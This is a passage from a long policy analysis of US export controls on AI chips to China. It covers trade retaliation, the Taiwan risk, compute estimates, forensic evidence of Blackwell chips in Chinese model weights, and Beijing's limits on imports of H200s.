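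Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Copeland does not explain how leaders' expectations arise from objective conditions. This is a serious problem for using the theory to make predictions. A historian who knows that a war broke out can usually find leaders who were worried before it, but an official in Washington has to estimate p for a government that keeps its deliberations secret.

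### The oil embargo of 1941

Japan's attack on the United States is the best-known example supporting the theory. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July 1941 it occupied southern Indochina, from which its forces could reach Malaya, Singapore and the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and the oil shipments stopped. Japan had enough oil in reserve for perhaps two years, or less in a major war. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and invaded Southeast Asia, and within months it held the Dutch oilfields.

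Modern Diplomacy's *International Conflicts from the View of Trade Expectations Theory* (2020) links both this attack and Japan's 1904 attack on Russia to fears about future access to raw materials and trade. The embargo gave Japan's leaders a deadline, because each month of peace left them less fuel for a war.

However, Japan was already conquering its neighbours when the United States stopped supplying it with oil, so the embargo may have determined when war began more than whether it did. Lehmann (2009) also rejects the idea that Washington stumbled into the war. He finds that the United States had deliberately fostered Japan's dependence on American oil since soon after the First World War, and that using this dependence advanced American strategy.

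The comparison with chips is weak in several ways. Japan's oil reserves shrank every day, whereas China's stock of compute is growing, because chips work for years and its own factories add the equivalent of several hundred thousand H200s a year. China can also still apply to buy H200s. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for them in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and a country that felt strangled would presumably order more. The United States and China also both have nuclear weapons, which make a surprise attack far more dangerous for the attacker than it was in 1941.

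Japan could also solve its oil shortage by conquest, because an army that captures an oilfield can pump the oil. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, considers it implausible that China could capture Taiwan's chip factories and keep them running, because China has no substitute for the vital inputs that the United States and its allies supply.

The comparison with Japan might still hold in one respect, because China could also face a deadline. If China's leaders came to believe that American AI would soon be able to find their submarines or disable their missiles, they would have only a limited time to act, as Japan did, even while their own compute grew. Nothing China has done so far suggests that they believe this.

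### Retaliation so far

China has responded to American controls mainly by restricting minerals that American companies need. Most of the dates below come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chip technology and equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; stricter checks on graphite |
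| April 2025 | Tariffs on most of the world | Controls on seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | Extension of the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies | Much broader controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Suspension of the subsidiary rule, under a truce | Suspension of the mineral ban and the broader rare-earth controls |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented compute | Threat of countermeasures, then two more months' suspension of the mineral ban |

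China's control of mineral supplies gave it power over the United States. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, and its export controls helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. Both governments will soon have to decide whether to continue the truce, because the tariff relief and the pause on the broader rare-earth controls end on 10 January 2027 and the pause on the mineral ban ends on 27 January.

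The rule on rented compute tested the truce just before Trump visited Shenzhen for a summit of Pacific governments. The Commerce Department released the rule on Monday 16 November. The next day China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule took effect on Thursday, the same day Trump and Xi met. Xi said the two countries should prevent escalation and manage the differences they could not yet resolve. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips.

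Beijing then barely responded to the rule. On 23 November a foreign ministry spokesman, asked whether China was negotiating to buy less advanced American chips, only referred to earlier statements, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. On 24 November China extended its suspension of the mineral ban. Six days later it announced export controls on some advanced robots, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) treats these mainly as a response to American restrictions on robots in July.

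The mild response is evidence against the idea that each new denial brings the two countries closer to conflict, though it may have had more to do with Trump than with chips. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing blame divisions within Trump's administration for the new controls and want to preserve their relationship with him. That restraint may not last. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that limits on chipmaking equipment, like those in the MATCH Act, would probably be "a pretty big red line". Congress may pass the act in the same month the truce comes up for renewal.

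Export controls have so far provoked damaging retaliation, but all of it has been economic, and it has led to negotiations. GZERO Media argues that a new cold war over AI is unlikely because the two economies depend on each other heavily.

### China as a supplier

Beijing's official case against the November rule is mostly about fairness. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, interfering in China's trade with other countries, and practising "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026). Chinese officials also say the rule breaks understandings between the two leaders and disrupts global supply chains. On 1 December the commerce ministry added that limits on remote access and advanced chips were meant to suppress China's AI development, according to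 The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

The accusation of suppression is accurate for some versions of American policy. McGuire's goal, for example, requires China to have as little compute as possible. The complaint about third countries is also reasonable, since the rule restricts which customers a Malaysian company may serve with chips it already owns.

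But China behaves in much the same way when it is the supplier. Its suspended rare-earth controls of October 2025 would have required licences for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. When China announced the robot controls, its commerce ministry defended them much as an American official could defend controls on the H200. It said that the robots could serve in reconnaissance and bomb disposal, that the rules followed common international practice, and that officials would approve applications that met the requirements, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026).

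Beijing also faces the same choice as Washington, between refusing all sales to an adversary and refusing only sales to its armed forces. China has suspended the part of its 2024 mineral rules that bans nearly all sales to the United States, but its separate ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users has stayed in force throughout the truce, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes. China is therefore trying to sell gallium to American civilians while keeping it from the Pentagon. The United States would face the same difficulty in selling chips to Alibaba but not to the Chinese army.

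The minerals are more like Japan's oil than AI chips are, because manufacturers use them up and need more. Yet the United States responded to losing them by negotiating and looking for other suppliers. In November 2026, Trump promoted deals with India, Japan and Australia to reduce reliance on any single foreign source. This suggests that a powerful country with time to find alternatives will look for them before it considers fighting. It also supports critics of chip controls, who expect China to do the same.

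### Taiwan

TSMC's factories in Taiwan make the best American AI chips. If China can buy those chips, a war that destroyed the factories would cut off its supply as well as America's. Denying China the chips gives it less to lose from such a war, and some critics fear this could even make an attack on Taiwan attractive to Beijing, since China's own factories would keep working while the United States lost its main source of new compute.

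Defense Priorities doubts that chips matter this much to whether China invades Taiwan. It argues that Taiwan's chip industry gives China little reason to invade, because China could not run the factories, and would do little to deter it, because Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it believes it is losing its chance of unification. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence, notes that trade did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine and that Russia later redirected its energy exports with manageable disruption.

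The fear that China would attack to cripple American AI is harder to dismiss, but selling China chips would do little to remove this motive. Suppose Taiwan's factories would make 100 units of AI compute next year, and the United States let China buy 10 of them. If China destroyed the factories, it would lose 10 units and everyone else would lose 90, so it would still gain in relative terms, as it would if it bought nothing. For China to lose as much as everyone else, the United States would have to sell it about as much compute as everyone else gets combined, which almost nobody proposes.

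China still buys many ordinary chips from Taiwan for phones, cars and machinery, so the controls have removed only part of its stake in the island's factories. A war would also expose China to American military intervention, sanctions and the possible use of nuclear weapons. Access to AI chips matters little compared with these consequences, so it probably has little effect on Beijing's decision about whether to start one.

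### Whether a rival left behind takes more risks

Critics of denial expect a country that is short of compute to use less of it for safety. Chips that are being used to test one model cannot be used to train the next, and a laboratory under political pressure to catch up will be tempted to test less. Denial also gives the country more reason to steal models and to reject limits that would preserve its rival's lead.

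Supporters of denial answer that a close race is more dangerous. A laboratory three months behind could take the lead by skipping four months of tests, while one 18 months behind would still be 14 months behind after skipping them, so it would gain much less. The leader could also slow down without losing its lead.

Both effects can be real, because one concerns how much pressure the laggard feels and the other how much it can gain by giving in to that pressure. A laggard can also do harm without winning, for instance by releasing the weights of a poorly tested model. Rival companies at home may also keep the leader from using its lead to slow down.

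Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) tries to deal with this last problem. It calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and eventually global cooperation. Amodei has supported chip controls for years, so he presumably thinks the United States can deny China chips and still win its cooperation. His plan depends on this, since American companies will find it hard to keep to a slower pace if China doesn't slow down too.

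In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a more violent way a race could slow down. They expect a state that sees a rival close to dominating AI to sabotage the rival's projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could be stable because no state would try to dominate if it expected sabotage.

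Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want governments to track AI chips and keep them from rogue actors, so they do not oppose export controls. But their theory implies that seeking the largest possible lead is dangerous, because the closer the United States came to achieving it, the more reason China would have to attack. A shorter lead would be less provocative, if China could see that the United States was using it for testing. The theory also depends on the judgment of officials, who could fail to notice a breakthrough or could bomb a data centre over one that never happened.

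### Talks and bargaining

Talks in the second half of 2026 suggest that denial has not made Beijing refuse to discuss safety. Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump and Xi agreed later that month to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November.

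The talks continued after the rule on rented compute, at least between the two leaders. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that both had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. A spoken promise that doesn't define a "major" operation is a weak commitment, but it shows that Beijing will discuss AI safety within days of a new chip restriction.

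Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the prospects for safety talks had probably narrowed, but she blamed the scandal over diverted Nvidia chips and infighting in Washington. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks confidence in the American lead makes Trump more willing to talk, which supports the case for denial. Chan also thinks a grand bargain or an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The critics' prediction could still prove right in a harder negotiation, where each side would have to give up something valuable or let the other inspect its data centres.

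Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that offering to relax chip controls in return for concessions would give Washington less leverage than it appears to. Efficient algorithms, smuggling and the growing importance of wide AI adoption make chips less of a chokepoint, and erratic American policy leaves allies unsure what to follow. Chatham House would combine export controls with limits on training compute, restrictions on how people can use models, and checks on cloud customers.

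A control is useful in a negotiation only if the other side wants it gone and the government that imposed it is willing to remove it. Beijing has shown little interest in the H200. It would certainly like Blackwell chips, but Trump told Fox News that the United States could allow their sale in two or three years, which gives Beijing a reason to wait instead of making concessions. Chipmaking equipment would be worth more to China, but supporters of limits on it in Congress want to write them into law, and Trump could not then trade them away on his own. The one clear exchange so far, in 2025, swapped the subsidiary rule for relief from rare-earth controls, and neither side gave up anything for safety.

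### One state with most of the power

Denial might also be dangerous if it succeeds. If advanced AI is as powerful as its supporters claim, a lasting American monopoly would give one government and a few companies power that nobody outside the country could check. Anthropic's own argument that AI may free dictators from needing many people to carry out repression also applies to the United States. An American president with the same tools would depend on fewer people who might refuse an order.

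Supporters of denial reply that the United States has elections, courts and a free press, and that the alternative may be a one-party state with the same lead. This is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that these institutions would survive a technology that made their cooperation unnecessary.

Selling chips to Beijing would be a poor remedy for concentrated power, because it would add a second centre and do nothing for the countries that depend on either one. Chatham House points out that American and Chinese companies dominate AI infrastructure, so any controls built on it last only as long as Washington or Beijing wants them to. It advises other countries to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded states, so that no single actor controls every layer. The United States could help them do this while refusing to sell to China, but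 it would have to accept less control over its friends.

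## How much more American chips would add to Chinese AI

People who want a large American lead and people who fear one both assume that chips go a long way towards deciding how good Chinese AI can be. For a single training run, the effect of more chips is easy to calculate:

Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of training

Ten thousand H200s, each capable of 989.5 trillion operations per second, would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their peak speed. That is close to outside estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, though OpenAI has never published the figure. A hundred thousand H200s would perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations in the same time. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could at most double both totals, since the H200 is twice as fast at it.

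About 13,200 of Huawei's 910C chips would match the raw speed of the 10,000 H200s. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) argues that the real difference is larger, because Huawei's software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in big clusters. The institute estimates that with H200s, Chinese laboratories could build training clusters as capable as the best American ones for about 50% more. For inference, the cost would range from about the same to five times as much, depending on the task. For a company that could buy H200s freely, any extra cost would be a much smaller obstacle than a lack of chips.

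### The 880,000 licensed chips

By May 2026 the US government had licensed the sale of roughly 880,000 chips to Chinese companies. If all of them were H200s and all worked on one training run for 90 days at the same efficiency, they would perform about 2.7 × 10^27 operations, 88 times as many as the 10,000 chips would.

No single training run would use all 880,000 H200s. More than ten companies received approval, according to The Indian Express, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports a limit of 75,000 chips per customer. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rivals and would not pool their chips to train one model. A run that size would also need very fast links between the chips, and the chips would draw more than 600 megawatts before cooling.

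A company with the maximum of 75,000 H200s could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days if it used every chip for one model. But it would also need chips to serve customers and run experiments. If it divided its compute as OpenAI has, half would go to customers and about a tenth of the rest to final training runs. Over a year, those runs would total about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, only one and a half times as many as the 10,000-chip run.

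Most of the licensed chips may never have reached a Chinese data centre. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 80,000 chips. The Indian Express, citing Reuters, reports that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Chinese regulators had not approved large imports. At the same price those would cost $18 billion, so most of them cannot have come from that quarter's sales, and the 600,000 figure should be treated with some caution.

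### Counting each country's compute

Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. An H200 counts as one because it differs from the H100 only in its memory. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of them, or about 14 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

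Epoch AI starts from estimates of how many chips each maker has sold, and divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending and its own study of large data centres. Its Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all of these:

| Source of China's compute | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
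|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total comes from adding up the four low figures and the four high ones. It would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true range is probably narrower, provided the four ranges are sound. The ranges for smuggling and renting may not be. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors described a single $2.5 billion smuggling scheme in March 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median of 660,000 for all smuggling through 2025, almost 50% more than ChinaTalk's total.

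Two cross-checks offer some support. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared numbers only after they had finished, but the second admits that this method involves more guesswork and that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. A reader of the first article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials measured it in 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million ChinaTalk counts inside China.

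The American lead is about 14 to 1 counting what each country's companies own, but only 5 to 1 counting everything China can use. Both ratios are rough because they omit American owners outside the big five, and the second also counts some chips twice because Chinese companies rent them from Oracle and others. Others have used estimates between these two ratios, from 9 to 1 up to 12 to 1, to design export limits.

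Adding 880,000 H200s would increase the compute that China can use by about 31%, and the compute located inside China by nearly half. That is a big gain for China but modest by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (range 1.3 million to 2.2 million), and that the five best-supplied American developers together were using about 6.1 million.

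The November 2026 rule on rented compute could matter more than the H200 licences. If it ended all the foreign rentals in ChinaTalk's count, China would lose about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than the licences offered. The actual loss should be smaller, because small rentals can continue and BIS may license large ones. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". By ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips already make up 36% of China's compute. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which expected them to reach a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

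The Institute for Progress also made a comparison limited to chips produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, it expected the United States to get 21 times as much new compute as China if companies used 8-bit arithmetic, and 49 times as much if they could use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support but Hopper chips do not. Unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the lead to between 6.7 times and just above parity. The estimate near parity assumes enormous Chinese demand and factories that switch from Blackwells to H200s to meet it. The January 2026 rule did not allow sales on that scale, and the Chinese government did not want them.

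### What Chinese developers report

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that a lack of compute was the only thing keeping China's best laboratories from catching up with American ones, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). In January Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He put China's chances of overtaking them at "below 20 percent" and called even that very optimistic, according to Egypt Independent. A Tencent official gave a similar warning around the same time.

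These people know their companies' needs better than any outsider, but they also had something to gain. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) quotes an analyst who suggested that the January speakers were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's chips. Liang's words are more convincing because he did not expect the public to read them, but a founder talking to investors also has reasons to say that he lacks only expensive hardware.

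Chinese developers' choice of chips is better evidence, because they pay for the chips. AI Frontiers notes that developers trained 100 of 103 Chinese models from 2024 on American hardware. That shows a strong preference for American chips when developers can get them, but doesn't show how much worse the models would have been without them. The count also leaves out models whose developers did not disclose their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform, found that few developers disclose it.

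The count is also out of date. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists several newer models that their developers say were trained on Chinese chips, including one that Baidu trained on more than 5,000 of its own processors. The payments company Ant Group also reported training its Ling models on Chinese chips at close to the performance of Nvidia's H800. But its latest Ling models seem to have started out on Nvidia hardware.

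### Traces of Blackwell in published models

The evidence about Ling comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, studied published model weights. He found signs of Blackwell chips in six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of Kimi), MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies matched the older Hopper chips.

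Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers. A program generates them from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. A GPU splits this job among many threads, and the number of threads depends on how many cores the chip has. Suppose one chip fills a row of cells with four threads and another uses five. The fifth cell gets the first thread's second number on the first chip, but the fifth thread's first number on the second chip. The same seed therefore leaves a different pattern on each kind of chip.

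Training changes nearly all of these numbers, but a few remain, for instance in the parts of a model that represent symbols absent from its training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and chip layouts for one that would reproduce them. He calculated that, with so many attempts, the best match from luck alone would be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary random variation. The strongest matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

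He also tried the method on real chips, according to the Russian-language article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A Blackwell B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a Hopper H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving numbers and the B300 failed to. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already disclosed their hardware.

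This is strong evidence of which chip generated a model's initial random numbers. It is weaker evidence of which chips trained the model, since a company could generate those numbers on one machine and train on others, though it would have little reason to. The weights also do not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. AMD's MI300X, which also needs an export licence for China, can produce the Blackwell pattern when configured unusually. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models.

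The method works only on models with published weights, and it may not work for long. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Blackwells and would probably remove the evidence (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). If DeepSeek tried to remove it, it missed some. Now that the method is public, a company that wants to hide its hardware can generate the numbers on a different chip.

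DePue estimates that Moonshot needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells for two to three months to train Kimi K3, although anything from 1,000 to 8,000 is possible. The Russian article gives 4,500, so the estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. By the official measure of speed, 3,000 B200s equal about 6,800 H200s, so the 880,000 licensed chips could have handled about 130 such runs at once. A Chinese company can evidently gather enough chips to train one strong model even when Washington forbids their sale.

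It is harder to say how much the Blackwells improved these models. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper chips, so Blackwells were useful to Chinese developers in 2026 but not essential.

### A lag of about four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the frontier by about four months. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so critics of export controls can cite this as evidence that withholding chips achieves little.

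The lag is surprisingly small if compute matters as much as Liang and Lin say. By McGuire's figures, the compute in a frontier training run grows about 4.2-fold a year, or about 1.6-fold in four months. If compute alone determined quality, a developer with a tenth as much compute would be about 19 months behind, and one with a hundredth would be more than three years behind. Something besides compute must be closing most of the gap.

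One candidate is efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that save compute, such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The timing is consistent with the controls causing this shift, but Chinese companies had less money than American ones and would have needed to economise anyway. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, reports that Chinese developers also relaxed some accuracy requirements to gain speed and lower costs. Anyone can read a published method, and a company with ten times the chips can apply it ten times as widely, so these savings narrow the gap only until American companies adopt them.

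Distillation from American models also helps, because it gives a developer some of the benefit of the compute used to train those models without the cost. The House Select Committee on the CCP lists distillation among the ways Chinese companies build up their AI, and Feith told the Senate that they do it at scale. Chip controls cannot stop it, but a company that relies on it has to wait for someone else to build a better model first, so it works much better for following closely than for taking the lead.

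A company short of chips can also devote a larger share of its compute to one model. The share of research compute that MiniMax used for final training runs was more than twice OpenAI's. This keeps MiniMax's best model closer to the frontier but leaves less compute for experiments that might improve the next one.

The measure may also understate the American lead. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and the comparison leaves out models that American companies have built but not released. It also measures how soon a developer matches a known score, which is easier than discovering how to reach it.

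Even an exact figure for the lag could not show what the controls achieved, because Chinese companies kept getting American chips. According to ChinaTalk, they legally bought about 116,000 H800s and 121,000 A800s in the year before Washington restricted those chips, and then about 1.5 million H20s. The controls were severe on paper. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best controlled Nvidia chip was 23.6 times as fast as the best one Chinese companies could freely buy, until the policy change for the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times. But some Chinese companies were using Blackwell chips despite the controls.

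A four-month lag alone is not enough to tell how much chips matter to model quality. If they hardly matter, the lag would be small whether or not the controls worked. It would also be small if chips matter a great deal but smugglers and foreign data centres supplied enough of them. The first explanation suggests that controls are pointless, and the second that better enforcement would have a large effect.

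A growing lag would be just as ambiguous. American companies are spending far more on compute each year, and Chinese ones are short of capital as well as chips, so the lag could grow even if Washington lifted every restriction.

### The best model and everything else

Moonshot could train Kimi K3 but could not serve everyone who wanted to use it. It soon ran out of capacity and put new subscribers on a waiting list, and it recommends at least 64 H20s to run a single copy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The H200 has faster memory, so a copy would probably need fewer than 64 of them. Even at 64 per copy, the 880,000 licensed chips could run 13,750 copies, each answering many users at once.

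Several other Chinese companies had the same trouble in early 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026). Zhipu cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level, raised its prices and later refunded customers. DeepSeek's service failed for nearly 12 hours. ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival holiday to free up chips. These events are better evidence of a shortage than speeches are, since a company is unlikely to turn away paying customers to make a political point.

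Agents will probably make the shortage worse. An agent carries out a long task by itself, calling the model repeatedly, and Zhipu's chief executive said that this takes tens or hundreds of times as much text as answering a question. The number of agents a country can use for software or research depends heavily on how many chips it has.

Chip sales would therefore increase how much AI China can run more than they would improve its best model, at least in the short term. The two are connected, because agents and experiments help to build the next model. DeepSeek's founder may have had in mind that a laboratory with enough computing power for one large training run but few experiments has to guess which ideas to use in that run.

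Chip controls do less to limit the use of Chinese models in other countries. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, companies elsewhere began serving it on their own hardware. Moonshot loses customers and revenue when chips are short in China, but users abroad can still get the model from those companies.

### Data that would isolate the effect of the controls

The most basic gap in the evidence is how much compute each Chinese developer has, which nobody outside a few companies knows. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese-headquartered companies, and none would say. A rule requiring them to identify these customers and report their chip-hours would replace the least certain number in ChinaTalk's estimate with reported figures. BIS could also report chip deliveries under each licence, by month and buyer.

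Researchers would also need to know, for each model, how many operations the developer used in the final training run, how many it used in failed runs and experiments, what kinds of chips it used, and how much of the training data came from other companies' models. They could then try to estimate how much a Chinese model improves when its developer has twice the compute and everything else stays the same. Developers have little reason to publish any of this information, especially if it would reveal chips they should not have had.

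Researchers could also learn from a sudden change in supply. Data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If many don't get one, researchers could compare Chinese developers that relied on rented chips with those that own theirs, before and after the deadline. The comparison should cover prices, waiting lists, usage limits and scores on private tests that developers can't train for. If the two groups had followed similar trends until the deadline and the renters then fell behind, that would be good evidence that a shortage of compute was holding them back.

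Other factors would make the results hard to interpret. Companies that rent abroad may be bigger or more ambitious than those that don't, some would find other chips, and DeepSeek plans to train its next main model on Huawei's processors in 2027 anyway. Customers would notice rationing within weeks, but any loss of quality might not show until late in the year, because the models released that spring would already have finished most of their training.

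## Whether sales slow or speed China's own chip industry

Defenders of sales have long warned of moves like DeepSeek's plan to train on Huawei's chips. They predict that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers will have fewer customers, less revenue and less reason to improve. Kumar (2025) argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* that export controls only pushed China to build its own chips. Opponents of sales predict that Beijing will build up its industry whatever America sells, and will use imports to fill the gap until Chinese chips are ready. If they are right, sales give China more compute now without delaying its independence.

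The H200 offered a fairly good test. It was better than any chip China could make, and Washington had agreed to sell it.

### A year of H200 sales

Chinese technology companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of December 2025, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. Nvidia told customers it hoped to ship the first 40,000 to 80,000 by mid-February if Beijing agreed, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials had already held emergency meetings about whether to let the chips in.

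In January, Beijing reportedly allowed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba to import large numbers of H200s, a decision the Hungarian site HWSW called an almost complete reversal (*Megcsipkedték a kínai gyártók az Nvidiát a helyi piacon*). By May, Washington had cleared about ten buyers, but none of the chips had arrived. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that shipments had begun but that the number was "very few" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*).

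In August, Nvidia was still assuming no revenue from data-centre processors in China for the quarter ending 25 October, but it sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there that quarter. On 6 November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). On 17 November, Colette Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

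### Whether both figures can be right

At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 89,000 H200s, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Financial Express notes that the sum also covers other Hopper products, so the true number is probably lower.

Both can be right if most of the chips in Hong Kong did not count as sales. A company normally records revenue when a buyer takes control of the goods, so chips that Nvidia still owned would not appear in the $2.4 billion. CNA also reports that several big internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s, and nine such deliveries would account for the full $2.4 billion. The size of the stockpile also matches an earlier figure, though that may be a coincidence. Nvidia reportedly held 700,000 chips in December 2025. About 100,000 of them were GH200s, which combine a Hopper chip with an ordinary processor, and the other 600,000 were H200s.

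There are still reasons to doubt the larger figure. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips stored there have already left the United States under licence. In mid-July, Kessler had called such exports minimal, so nearly all 600,000 chips would have had to arrive in less than four months. The 25% tariff on them would have raised about $4 billion, which should show up in US customs receipts. Nvidia gave its sales figure to investors and can face legal penalties for misleading them, while the Hong Kong figure comes from two anonymous people.

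Even if the stockpile is much smaller, licensed sales met less than 5% of the orders that Chinese companies had placed by the end of 2025.

### Why Beijing limits imports

Chinese officials do not want to rely more on American technology, and they fear that good foreign chips will slow China's chipmakers. They considered making companies buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference. This would let in American chips for training, where Chinese ones are weakest, while keeping the large and growing inference market for Chinese suppliers.

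Chinese technology companies want Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China. Nvidia had planned to charge about 1.5 million yuan for an eight-chip module, though a server also includes other parts. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price.

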